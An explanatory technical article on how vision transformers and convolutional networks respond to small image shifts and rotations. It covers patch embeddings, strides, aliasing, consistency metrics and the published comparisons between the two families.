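# Vision transformers and convolutional networks under small shifts and rotations

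## The two kinds of image classifier and the tests used on them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually train and test them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. Two designs dominate the field. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over the picture and reduces its resolution in steps. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and uses attention, a method from language processing, to relate the vectors to one another.

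Moving a photograph by a pixel can change the label a classifier gives it, even though the photograph still depicts the same thing. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved test pictures by a single pixel and ran them through six CNNs. The top label changed in up to 30% of cases, depending on the network and how the picture was moved. Researchers disagree about whether ViTs are more or less prone to this, partly because they have moved the pictures and counted failures in different ways.

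### From 224 by 224 pixels to a label

The usual input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that later comparisons often use as a baseline. Its first layer has 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. A filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by learned weights, outputs the sum of the products and moves on by two pixels, a step length called the stride. Because the filter stops only at every second row and column, its output, called a feature map, measures 112 by 112. A max-pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 window, again with a stride of two, which reduces the map to 56 by 56.

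Sixteen blocks follow in four stages. Each block has three convolutions, with filters 1, 3 and 1 positions wide, and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The last three stages each begin with another stride of two, so the map shrinks to 28, 14 and then 7 positions a side, while the number of channels (one map per filter) grows from 256 to 2,048. Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean over the 49 positions. The last layer turns these means into 1,000 scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. The five strides of two multiply to 32, so neighbouring positions on the final map are 32 pixels apart in the picture. If the picture shifts by a distance that is not a multiple of the stride, the filters stop at different points of the scene.

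Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, did without the stack of filters. Their ViT lays a fixed grid over a picture of height $H$ and width $W$ and cuts it into squares of $P$ by $P$ pixels, which gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \times 224}{16^2} = 196$$

patches for the common patch size of 16. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. One trained matrix, the same for all patches, maps these values to a vector, the token, which has 768 entries in the model size "Base" and more in the larger ones. Programmers typically implement this step as a convolution whose filter width and stride both equal the patch size, as *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) explains. A ViT thus has a stride too, a single one of 16 pixels at the very start, and a shift of a few pixels changes which pixels share a token.

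Attention on its own ignores order: if the tokens change places, the outputs change places with them and are otherwise the same. The ViT therefore adds to each token a position embedding, a learned vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. It also puts an extra "class token" in front, which brings the sequence to 197. Twelve layers follow in the Base model. In each of them every token produces a query, a key and a value, all three by learned linear maps. The product of one token's query with another token's key measures how much the one should draw on the other, and a softmax function turns these products into weights that add up to one. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ as the length of a key, the output is

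$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

a weighted average of the values for each token. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. After the last layer the class token alone goes to the classifier, which computes the 1,000 scores from it.

The number after the slash in a model's name is the patch size. For the same picture, ViT-B/32 has 49 patches and ViT-H/14 has 256. Smaller patches require more computation because they produce more tokens, and every token attends to every other.

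Every layer of a CNN is built on the assumption that position should not matter. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that in a ViT only the small per-token networks treat all positions alike, and the model has to learn the spatial relations between patches from data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. With 14 to 300 million training images, the ViTs scored higher. A ViT pre-trained on 300 million images reached 88.55% on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a very large ResNet with the same pre-training. However, high accuracy on unmoved images does not guarantee that the labels stay stable when the images move. A larger training set is one possible remedy, discussed later.

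Some later transformers borrow from CNNs. Swin restricts attention to local windows and merges patches in steps, so its resolution falls as a CNN's does, and CvT inserts convolutions. Shift invariance was one motive for both designs, as *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) notes, but small shifts can still change the models' outputs.

### Invariance and equivariance

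Write $x$ for a picture, $T_\delta x$ for the same picture after a shift by $\delta$ (so many rows, so many columns), and $f(x)$ for the classifier's output. The classifier is invariant to shifts if

$$f(T_\delta x) = f(x)$$

for every picture and every shift. A feature map $F(x)$ inside the network should behave differently. When the object moves to the right, its trace on the map should move to the right as well, which is equivariance:

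$$F(T_\delta x) = T_\delta F(x).$$

Zhang (2019) states both definitions in this form in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*. Equivariant maps make an invariant classifier easy to build, as Azulay and Weiss show in a short proof. If a shift only moves the values of a map to other positions, the sum over all positions stays the same, and so does everything the network computes from that sum. ResNet-50 averages its final maps over all positions, so it would be invariant, apart from effects at the picture's edges, if all its strides were one.

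Strides also complicate the definition of equivariance. If a layer halves the resolution, shifting the input by one pixel should move the output by half a position, which the grid does not allow. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues therefore count a layer as equivariant if its output either moves by one whole position or stays in place.

The result of a test also depends on which output it compares. The 1,000 probabilities may change with every pixel of shift while the top label stays the same, so a test on labels is more lenient than a test on probabilities. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, also examine the vector that the network computes before the final layer, because many applications use that vector directly. They search 1,300 pictures of the same class for the one with the nearest vector and check whether shifting the query picture changes the result. All scores below refer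 to the label unless the text mentions this stricter test.

### Kinds of shift

Shifting an image pushes some pixels off one side and leaves a gap on the other. A classifier's scores depend heavily on how the tester handles the lost pixels and fills the gap.

In a circular shift, pixels pushed off one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. The pixel in row $h$ and column $w$ of the shifted picture comes from row $(h-\delta_h) \bmod H$ and column $(w-\delta_w) \bmod W$ of the original. The shift is exact and loses no information, so any change in the output comes from the network and not from the edges. Zhang used circular shifts on small pictures for this reason. However, they create an artificial seam where opposite edges meet, so a strip of sky from the top of a photograph may appear below the grass.

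A crop-shift imitates a slight turn of the camera. Shifman and Weiss follow the usual ImageNet routine, which resizes a picture to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts a 224 by 224 window out of the middle. They then move the window. Moving it one pixel to the right removes a column of pixels at the left and adds one at the right. The window has 33 possible positions in each direction, which gives 1,089 different crops of one picture. It is implausible that a one-pixel shift changes the scene enough to justify a different label, even though the two crops do not contain exactly the same information. Azulay and Weiss observe that people cannot see the difference.

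Shrinking the picture and moving it about on a larger canvas avoids this loss, but it produces a kind of image that is rare in the network's training data. Azulay and Weiss reduced pictures to 100 pixels on the shorter side, placed them at random on a black square of 224 by 224 pixels and moved them by one pixel. In a variant, they filled the border with a weighted average of nearby picture pixels. The choice of protocol has a large effect. ResNet-50 from the software library PyTorch changed its top label for 6.1% of pictures after a one-pixel crop-shift and for 20% after a one-pixel shift on the black canvas. For the version in the Keras library, the figures were 14% and 29%.

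Real objects seldom move by a whole number of pixels, so a realistic test also needs fractional shifts, which require a rule for estimating the values between pixels. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) treats the pixels as samples of a smooth curve $z$ at spacing $T$, so a shift by $\Delta$ replaces the sample $z(kT)$ with $z(kT+\Delta)$. The paper enlarges the image $n$ times with an interpolation consistent with this assumption, then moves it by $m$ pixels, which shifts it by $m/n$ of an original pixel. It also uses bilinear interpolation, a simpler rule that averages the four nearest pixels. A network that is perfectly stable under whole-pixel shifts may still fail under fractional ones, and *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) includes a simple attack on CNNs that exploits this.

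Rotations combine these difficulties. A turn by an angle $\theta$ around the centre sends the pixel at $(u,v)$ to

$$(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta,\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta),$$

which for small angles almost always lies between grid points, so the computer must interpolate. The corners of the turned picture stick out of the frame and leave empty triangles behind, which most tests fill with black. A rotation by five degrees is thus also a fractional shift, by a different amount at each place, and a change of border.

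### Three scores

Let $S$ be the set of movements that a test allows, for instance all crop-shifts of up to three pixels. Consistency is the probability that a random movement from this set leaves the label of a random picture unchanged:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta \in S}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(T_\delta x) = f(x)\}\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Worst-case consistency replaces the average over movements by the minimum:

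$$C_{\min} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(T_\delta x) = f(x)\}\Big].$$

A picture now counts only if no allowed movement changes its label. Worst-case accuracy has the same shape but compares the prediction with the true label $y$:

$$A_{\min} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(T_\delta x) = y\}\Big].$$

Suppose a test applies eight shifts to each of ten pictures, and two of the pictures change label under one shift each. The label stays the same in 78 of the 80 trials, so consistency is 97.5%. Eight of the ten pictures keep their label under every shift, so worst-case consistency is 80%. If both changes had been on the same picture, consistency would still be 97.5%, but worst-case consistency would be 90%. Consistency can therefore be the same for a network with many slightly unstable pictures and one with a few very unstable pictures.

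Suppose the network labels seven of the ten pictures correctly before any shift, including the two unstable ones. Worst-case accuracy is then 50%, because five pictures are labeled correctly under all shifts. The other three stable pictures are labeled wrongly under all shifts, so they raise worst-case consistency but not accuracy. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would be perfectly consistent, so consistency scores mean little without ordinary accuracy beside them.

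Names and details vary between papers. Shifman and Weiss call worst-case consistency "adversarial robustness", and Michaeli and Soudry call worst-case accuracy "adversarial accuracy". Zhang's consistency compares two randomly shifted copies with each other instead of a shifted copy with the original. In the example above, the predictions for two independently drawn shifts of an unstable picture differ with probability 2 × (1/8) × (7/8), about 22%, so his formula gives 95.6%, compared with 97.5% for $C$.

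The set $S$ matters at least as much. Adding movements to it can only lower the two worst-case scores or leave them unchanged. Michaeli and Soudry, for example, test 169 whole-pixel shifts, from −6 to 6 pixels along each axis, and then 169 shifts in half-pixel steps, which reach only three pixels from the centre. Worst-case scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same set.

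### How far shifts and rotations alone can lower a CNN's accuracy

Fawzi and Frossard (2015) gave an early measure of the problem in *Manitest*. They computed how far a picture must be transformed, through a continuous series of shifted, rotated or rescaled versions, before the classifier changes its label. By this measure, ordinary CNNs for natural images were not invariant even to slight combinations of these transformations. However, this distance does not give the share of pictures that an opponent could make the network misclassify.

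In *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice*, Engstrom, Schmidt and colleagues measured that share in 2017 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. They combined every whole-pixel shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction with 100 evenly spaced rotations of up to 30 degrees, which gave 4,900 versions of each digit. A CNN classified 99.17% of the unmoved digits correctly, and 81.88% when the movement was random. When the attacker chose the worst of the 4,900 versions, accuracy fell to 0.01%. The accuracy of a second CNN, hardened against tiny malicious changes to individual pixels, fell to zero.

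An extended version, *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2019), added CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet. Shifts could reach roughly a tenth of the picture's width, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for 299-pixel-wide ImageNet pictures, and rotations could again reach 30 degrees. The table gives the standard networks' accuracy in per cent.

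| Data set | Unmoved | Random shift and rotation | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 89.8 | 71.0 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |

The worst-case MNIST score of 26.0% is far above the 2017 figure of 0.01%, but the later test used a different network and a coarser grid, and worst-case scores are sensitive to such details. On ImageNet, a random movement lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points and the worst one by about 45. Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts on all three data sets. The limits on movement are generous. People still recognise a dog after a 30-degree turn, but they notice the turn, whereas they don't notice the one-pixel shifts of Azulay and Weiss.

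A movement has only three parameters (two for the shift, one for the angle), so Engstrom and colleagues could try every point of the grid with little computation. They chose this over attacks that follow the network's gradient, which get stuck at local peaks in the error and miss most of the harmful movements. Taking the worst of ten random movements, which requires neither the full grid nor any knowledge of the network's inner workings, lowered ImageNet accuracy to 47.8%.

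Shifting a picture cuts off part of its content. To test whether this loss caused the failures, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on pictures placed on a black canvas large enough to hold every moved version in full. Accuracy on ImageNet still dropped from 73.6% to 15.4% under the worst movement, so missing content cannot explain the failures. They also counted how many movements in the grid made the network misclassify each picture. For most pictures only a few did, but for a significant minority a fifth or more did.

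Training on randomly shifted and rotated copies raised worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only a point and a half, to 32.9%, and lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random movements of each picture raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 52.8%, with no loss on unmoved pictures. Adding a majority vote over several randomly moved copies at test time raised it to about 56%, still some 20 points below the accuracy on unmoved pictures.

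All of these networks were CNNs. Since ViTs appeared, researchers have taken three views on how they compare with CNNs. Michaeli and Soudry argue that ViTs are more sensitive to small shifts than standard CNNs because their design lacks built-in invariance. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, ran a grid search over shifts and rotations on both families and found them about equally robust, as long as the ViT's patches were 16 pixels wide and not 32. Shifman and Weiss argue that both families remain fragile, even when trained on billions of images.

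## The view that the patch grid makes transformers more fragile

The argument that ViTs are more fragile than CNNs starts at the input layer. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) attribute the success of CNNs to their built-in shift equivariance, then identify the parts of a transformer that break it. The first is the patch embedding, which turns squares of pixels into tokens. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues identified the same problem at about the same time.

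### A convolution with a stride of sixteen

The patch embedding is a convolution with a stride of 16 pixels, so it computes only one in 256 of the outputs that a stride of one would give. Shifting the image changes which of these outputs the transformer receives.

A row of eight pixels can show the effect. In this example, the row is 0 0 0 9 5 0 0 0, each patch has four pixels, and the learned weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4. (ViT-Base learns 768 sets of weights, which all behave the same way.) The patches are [0 0 0 9] and [5 0 0 0], so the tokens are 4 × 9 = 36 and 1 × 5 = 5. The table shows what happens when the row shifts right and pixels that leave at the right end re-enter at the left.

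| Shift | Patches | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0 0 0 9] [5 0 0 0] | 36, 5 |
| 1 | [0 0 0 0] [9 5 0 0] | 0, 19 |
| 2 | [0 0 0 0] [0 9 5 0] | 0, 33 |
| 3 | [0 0 0 0] [0 0 9 5] | 0, 47 |
| 4 | [5 0 0 0] [0 0 0 9] | 5, 36 |

After a shift of one pixel, the bright spot that straddled the boundary lies inside a single patch, and both tokens change. With a stride of one, the same weights would have given eight outputs, 36 47 33 19 5 0 0 0, and the shift would have moved them one place to give 0 36 47 33 19 5 0 0, as the definition of equivariance requires. The patch embedding keeps only the first and fifth of the eight, so the tokens are 36 and 5 before the shift and 0 and 19 after it.

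After a shift of four, the original tokens return in swapped order. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues prove the general rule for any circular shift $\delta = qL + r$, where $L$ is the patch length and the remainder $r$ is smaller than $L$. Only $r$ affects the content of the tokens, while $q$ moves them along by $q$ places. In a ViT with 16-pixel patches, a shift of 35 pixels thus produces the same tokens as a shift of 3 pixels, two places further on. In two dimensions, 16-pixel patches give 16 × 16 = 256 possible sets of tokens. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, calls the offset that selects one of these sets the phase of the grid.

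A one-pixel shift of a real photograph replaces one column of 16 pixels in each of the 196 patches. The other 240 pixels stay in the patch, but each is now multiplied by a different weight. A patch of clear sky still gives nearly the same token, while a patch with an edge or a fine texture may give a very different one.

CNNs also skip positions, and ResNet-50's total stride is twice the patch size of a typical ViT, so total stride alone cannot make ViTs more fragile. But CNNs downsample gradually. Neighbouring filter positions in ResNet-50's first layer share five columns of pixels, and the network has learned layers between successive reductions. A ViT does all its downsampling in one step, without overlap. The argument therefore depends on the claim that one abrupt reduction does more harm than several gradual ones, which only experiments can settle.

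### Position embeddings, windows and subsampling

Plain attention ignores the order of the tokens, so it does not add to the problem. Ding and colleagues note that normalisation and the small per-token networks are equivariant too. In the last row of the table, tokens 36 and 5 have swapped, but a class token that draws on both would be the same. A ViT without position embeddings would therefore be invariant to circular shifts by any multiple of its patch size.

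The absolute position embeddings of a ViT remove even this, because the model adds the vector $p_1$ to whichever token comes first. Before the shift, the first layer receives $36 + p_1$ and $5 + p_2$. After the shift, it receives $5 + p_1$ and $36 + p_2$. A ViT can recognise the two inputs as the same picture only if it has learned to do so from examples.

Swin uses relative position embeddings instead. It adds a learned number to each product of query and key, and this number depends only on how far apart the two tokens are:

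$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)V.$$

Shifts affect a relative position bias less than an absolute embedding, because tokens that move together keep the same offset. But a circular shift changes the offset between two tokens when only one of them wraps around. In a row of four tokens, if A is in position 1 and D is in position 4, their offset is 1 − 4 = −3. After a circular shift by one position, D is in position 1 and A is in position 2, so the offset is +1 and the model adds a different bias. A crop-shift doesn't wrap tokens around, but it does bring in new ones at the edge.

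Many transformers also save computation by letting each token attend to only part of the picture, which reintroduces the grid at a larger scale. In window attention, tokens exchange information only within fixed windows. Suppose eight tokens a to h form the windows {a b c d} and {e f g h}. After a circular shift by one place, the windows are {h a b c} and {d e f g}, and token d shares a window with entirely different tokens. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues point out that any shift that is not a multiple of the window size regroups the tokens in this way. Swin's windows are seven tokens wide and its first tokens cover four pixels each, so in the first stage only shifts by multiples of 28 pixels leave the windows intact. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also prove that Swin's merging of patches between stages is another strided convolution.

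In subsampled attention, every token has a query, but the keys and values come from a coarser copy of the map made by a strided convolution. PVT, which uses this method, reduces the map by factors of 8, 4, 2 and 1 in its four stages. The tokens in these stages are 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart, so the keys are always 32 pixels apart in the picture. Twins, which combines windowed and subsampled attention, fell from 80.57% to 62.40% accuracy when Ding and colleagues picked the worst of 30 small shifts for each picture.

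### Traces of the grid in trained models

A network could learn to cancel the differences between one set of tokens and another, but several experiments suggest that it does so only partly.

Adversarial attacks provide some evidence for this view. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) reports attacks that mislead DeiT, a ViT trained with strong augmentation, by altering the pixels of a single patch. The alteration lost much of its effect when shifted by one pixel, but remained highly effective when moved to cover another patch exactly. Alignment with the grid therefore matters a great deal to an attack fitted to it. However, such attacks on a ResNet also fail after a one-pixel shift, so the loss of effect is not unique to ViTs.

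The patch grid also affects how much detail a model retains. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) tested vision encoders with 16-pixel patches on 512 by 512 pixel pictures of a regular grid of cells. It used small classifiers, or probes, to recover the cells from the frozen encoder's output. With 32 cells a side, every cell fills exactly one patch. With 48 a side, each patch is one and a half cells wide, so many cells straddle a patch boundary. Accuracy generally declined as the cells became smaller, but it could differ substantially between neighbouring grid sizes. The probes recovered cells well inside a patch more accurately than cells cut by a boundary.

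Ercan measured the effect on tasks that need an answer for every pixel. He ran DINOv2 and DINOv3, two large ViTs trained without labels, on four versions of each picture, with the patch grid moved by half a patch horizontally, vertically, in both directions or not at all. He aligned the four outputs and averaged them. On ADE20K, a test in which the model assigns every pixel to an object or surface, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.77% to 45.16% for DINOv2 and from 48.82% to 49.58% for DINOv3. The gains show that the grid's position affects the output, but they are small. They are also weak evidence about tasks that label the whole picture, where errors at the borders of objects matter less.

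Results for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are more mixed. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) list shifts of the patch boundary among the causes of unstable answers. They tested five model families on 1,000 picture-question pairs, placing each picture in either the top-left corner or the centre of a larger white canvas. The models consistently did worse with the picture in the corner, even though that placement preserves the original alignment with the patch grid in models that do not resize their input. Schild and de Melo attribute this to a learned preference for centred content. An object's position in the frame can evidently matter more than its alignment with the grid.

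### Convolution and attention in the same network

None of these experiments compares the two families directly. A fair comparison is hard because published models differ in much more than the use of attention. Hu and colleagues found that a transformer-style arrangement of the layers by itself raised one attention network's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. They therefore built a single network and changed only the operator that mixes information between positions.

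The shared network has four stages. Convolutions with 3 by 3 filters and a stride of two shrink the picture at the start and between stages. Each block consists of the mixing operator and a small per-token network, both with their own normalisation and shortcut. Hu and colleagues inserted five operators in turn:

- the shifted windows of Swin, seven positions wide
- halo attention, whose windows also take in a border three positions wide
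- the subsampled attention of PVT
- the 7 by 7 filters of ConvNeXt, a CNN from 2022 that adopts many design choices of transformers
- the deformable convolution of InternImage, a CNN whose nine sampling points move to places that depend on the picture

They trained each version at four sizes, with about 4.5, 30, 50 and 90 million parameters. Every network went through the ImageNet training images 300 times with the AdamW optimiser and the same augmentation, which included random colour changes, erased rectangles and blends of two pictures. But the convolutional networks trained on batches of 4,096 pictures and the attention networks on batches of 1,024, with the learning rate scaled to match, because larger batches suit convolution. The rate at which training randomly skipped blocks also varied.

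For the shift test, Hu and colleagues moved the pictures by up to 64 pixels. The table gives the consistency of networks of the 30-million size, and their accuracy before and after the largest shift, in per cent.

| Operator | Consistency, 4 px | 16 px | 32 px | 64 px | Accuracy, 0 px | 64 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable convolution (InternImage) | 96.5 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
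| 7 × 7 convolution (ConvNeXt) | 96.3 | 95.7 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 79.0 |
| Halo attention | 95.8 | 95.1 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Shifted windows (Swin) | 95.5 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 79.3 |
| Subsampled attention (PVT) | 95.2 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 87.6 | 82.1 | 79.2 |

Both convolutions were more consistent than all three kinds of attention at every tested distance from 4 to 52 pixels. Hu and colleagues suggest that PVT's operator performed poorly because it lacks translation equivariance. Halo attention and the two convolutions were also the most stable early in training, as expected if their stability comes partly from their design rather than the data.

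The best and worst operators are only 1.3 points apart at a shift of 4 pixels and 2.0 points apart at 16. Even at a shift of zero, each network's predictions matched on only 99.7 or 99.8% of the pictures, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are not meaningful. The families differ even less in accuracy. A shift of 16 pixels lowered every network's accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points, and at 64 pixels the ConvNeXt operator lost the most, 3.2 points.

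An appendix to *InternImage* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on complete models of comparable size, plotting the consistency of InternImage-T, ConvNeXt-T, PVTv2-B2 and Swin-T for shifts from 0 to 64 pixels. InternImage was the most stable, followed by ConvNeXt, PVTv2 and Swin. Hu and colleagues found the reverse order for the two transformers at most distances, which suggests that the rest of the network matters about as much as the type of attention.

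The two studies share seven authors, and in both, the operator those authors had designed came first, so they do not amount to independent confirmation. ConvNeXt's second-place result is less open to this suspicion because a different group designed the model. On rotated images, the same studies found smaller differences at small angles.

### Hybrids and plain ViTs

These results are weak evidence against ViTs, because Swin, PVT and halo attention have no 16-pixel patch grid and shrink their maps in several steps, as a CNN does. All five versions of Hu and colleagues' network also begin with the same overlapping convolutions. Their experiment shows that attention in windows or over subsampled maps is slightly less stable than convolution, but it cannot show the effect of cutting a picture into large patches.

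A plain ViT could even be more stable than these hybrids. Its patch embedding and position embeddings break equivariance, and Swin's windows and patch merging break it further. ConvNeXt also weakens the simple form of the argument, because the original version, though a convolutional network, also starts by cutting the image into non-overlapping patches, albeit only four pixels wide.

The best evidence against this view comes from tests of plain ViTs. Shifman and Weiss included one in their crop-shift experiments, on a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The ViT's score comes from their stricter test, which checks whether an image still has the same nearest neighbour after it is shifted. The table gives the results in per cent.

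| Model | Consistency, 1 px | Consistency, 9 px | Worst-case consistency, 1 px | Worst-case consistency, 9 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ViT | 71.0 | 52.4 | 37.2 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 63.4 | 46.3 | 10.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 83.1 | 70.9 | 59.2 | 21.2 |

The plain ViT came last at both distances and by both scores, and the differences are much larger than those between the hybrids. An adversary who can shift the crop by one pixel can change the retrieved picture for nearly two thirds of the ViT's inputs, compared with about four in ten for ConvNeXt-T. But the two CNNs are further apart in this column (12.9 points) than the ViT and ResNet-50 (9.1 points). Whatever makes ConvNeXt more stable than ResNet-50 has at least as large an effect as the choice between a ViT and a ResNet.

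Differences in training complicate the comparison. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, argue that comparing ViTs with ResNets often puts the CNN at a disadvantage, because ViTs usually have more advanced training recipes and components that did not exist when ResNet appeared. They recommend ConvNeXt as a fairer comparison and pair a ViT-B/16 with a ConvNeXt-B that has the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.5%, and nearly the same number of parameters. If ResNet-50 had the usual disadvantage in Shifman and Weiss's test, the ViT's last place behind it would be stronger evidence that the ViT is more fragile. The ViT's gap to ConvNeXt-T is harder to interpret because ConvNeXt-T was also more accurate.

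Ding and colleagues also measured label consistency in plain ViTs. They trained a small ViT, a base ViT and a Twins model from scratch on ImageNet, for 300 epochs with the same augmentation, and then applied random shifts of up to 15 pixels. Consistency was 86.6% for the small ViT, 85.6% for the base ViT and 91.3% for Twins. The plain ViTs, with their single large reduction, were thus about five points less stable than a hybrid that reduces its maps in steps, as the argument about abrupt reduction predicts. However, Twins was also more accurate, at 80.6% against 75.5% for the small ViT and 73.9% for the base ViT, and classifiers with less confident predictions change them more easily. The shifts also lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in all three models, between 0.5 and 0.8 points.

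That small loss of accuracy is the main difficulty for this view. According to *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021), the original ViT paper conjectured that ViTs have weaker translation invariance than CNNs. The 2021 paper tested this by moving the crop diagonally by up to 16 pixels. Accuracy fell only slightly for both families, and the paper concluded that a trained ViT has sufficient translation invariance.

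## The view that trained transformers are as stable as convolutional networks

The 2021 crop test suggests that training can give a ViT the stability its design lacks. Researchers who find the two families equally stable also question how much stability convolution provides, because the CNN layers that skip positions and the non-linear layers between them can both break equivariance.

### How strides break invariance in a CNN

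Zhang demonstrates the effect of skipping with a row of eight values, 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. A max-pooling layer that keeps the larger value of each successive pair returns 0 1 0 1. After a circular shift by one place, the row becomes 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1, and the layer returns 1 1 1 1. Averaging over all positions, as ResNet-50 does before its last layer, does not remove the difference, because the two averages are 0.5 and 1.

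Max-pooling computes the maximum at every position, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, and then discards every second value. The first step is equivariant, so the discarding must cause the problem. The eight maxima average 0.75 and contain an alternating part that lowers the odd-numbered values by 0.25 and raises the even-numbered ones by 0.25. If the layer keeps only the odd-numbered values, this part becomes a constant error of −0.25. After a shift by one, the error becomes +0.25, which accounts for the averages of 0.5 and 1.

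This is aliasing, in which fine detail that is sampled too coarsely reappears as false coarse detail and changes when the picture moves. According to the sampling theorem of signal processing, a wave is preserved only if it is sampled at least twice per cycle. Azulay and Weiss prove that if every wave in a feature map meets this condition, the sum over the kept positions is the same wherever the picture lies. They call such a map "shiftable".

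Without this property, exact invariance holds only for shifts by a multiple of the total stride. Azulay and Weiss put that stride at 60 pixels for the CNN InceptionResNetV2, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts meets the condition. For ResNet-50, one in 1,024 does. For a ViT with 16-pixel patches, one shift in 256 leaves the contents of the patches intact.

To find where invariance disappears, Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the intermediate layers of three pretrained CNNs and moved the crop by one pixel. For classifiers on early layers, the top label changed in fewer than 5% of cases. The rate rose with depth, as strides and non-linearities accumulated.

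### Blurring before skipping

Engineers usually prevent aliasing by blurring a signal before they subsample it. Zhang applied this to max-pooling by adding a blur between taking the maxima and subsampling them. With weights of 1, 2 and 1, divided by four, the eight maxima become 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every second value now gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 before the shift and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 after it. The individual values still differ, but both rows average 0.75 because this blur removes the alternating part entirely.

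The same change works for strided convolutions. The network computes the convolution with a stride of one, applies the non-linearity, blurs the result and then skips positions. The table gives Zhang's ImageNet results, in per cent, for the widest of his three blurs, which weights five neighbours 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. Consistency follows his formula, which compares two shifted crops with each other.

| Network | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
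|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 89.8 | 91.7 | 77.4 | 77.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 71.9 | 72.5 |

Blurring made every network more consistent. In ResNet-50 it helped more than doubling the number of layers, which raised consistency by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised accuracy, even though it removes information. The blurred ResNet-50 still gave two crops of the same picture different labels about 9% of the time. One reason is that Zhang left the first strided convolution unblurred, because running it with a stride of one at full resolution takes too much computation.

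Azulay and Weiss retested the blurred networks under their own protocols. With small pictures on a black canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the top label about 15% of the time. They trace the remaining failures to the non-linear layers and give the example of a single bright point. Blurring it with the five-value filter and keeping every second value gives 0 4 4 0 or, if the point started one place further left, 1 6 1 0. Both rows add up to 8, as the theory predicts. But if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, a common non-linearity that sets negative values to zero, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps one positive value. Blurring therefore guarantees invariance only in a linear network.

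Non-linear functions can cause aliasing because they create higher frequencies. Squaring a sine wave, for instance, produces a wave of twice the frequency, which aliases if the grid is too coarse for it. Shifting a layer's input by a whole number of grid places causes no such error, because the non-linearity acts on each place separately. But after one stride of two, a one-pixel shift of the image is half a grid place, and after two strides it is a quarter. Transformers also have many non-linear layers, so both families share this source of error.

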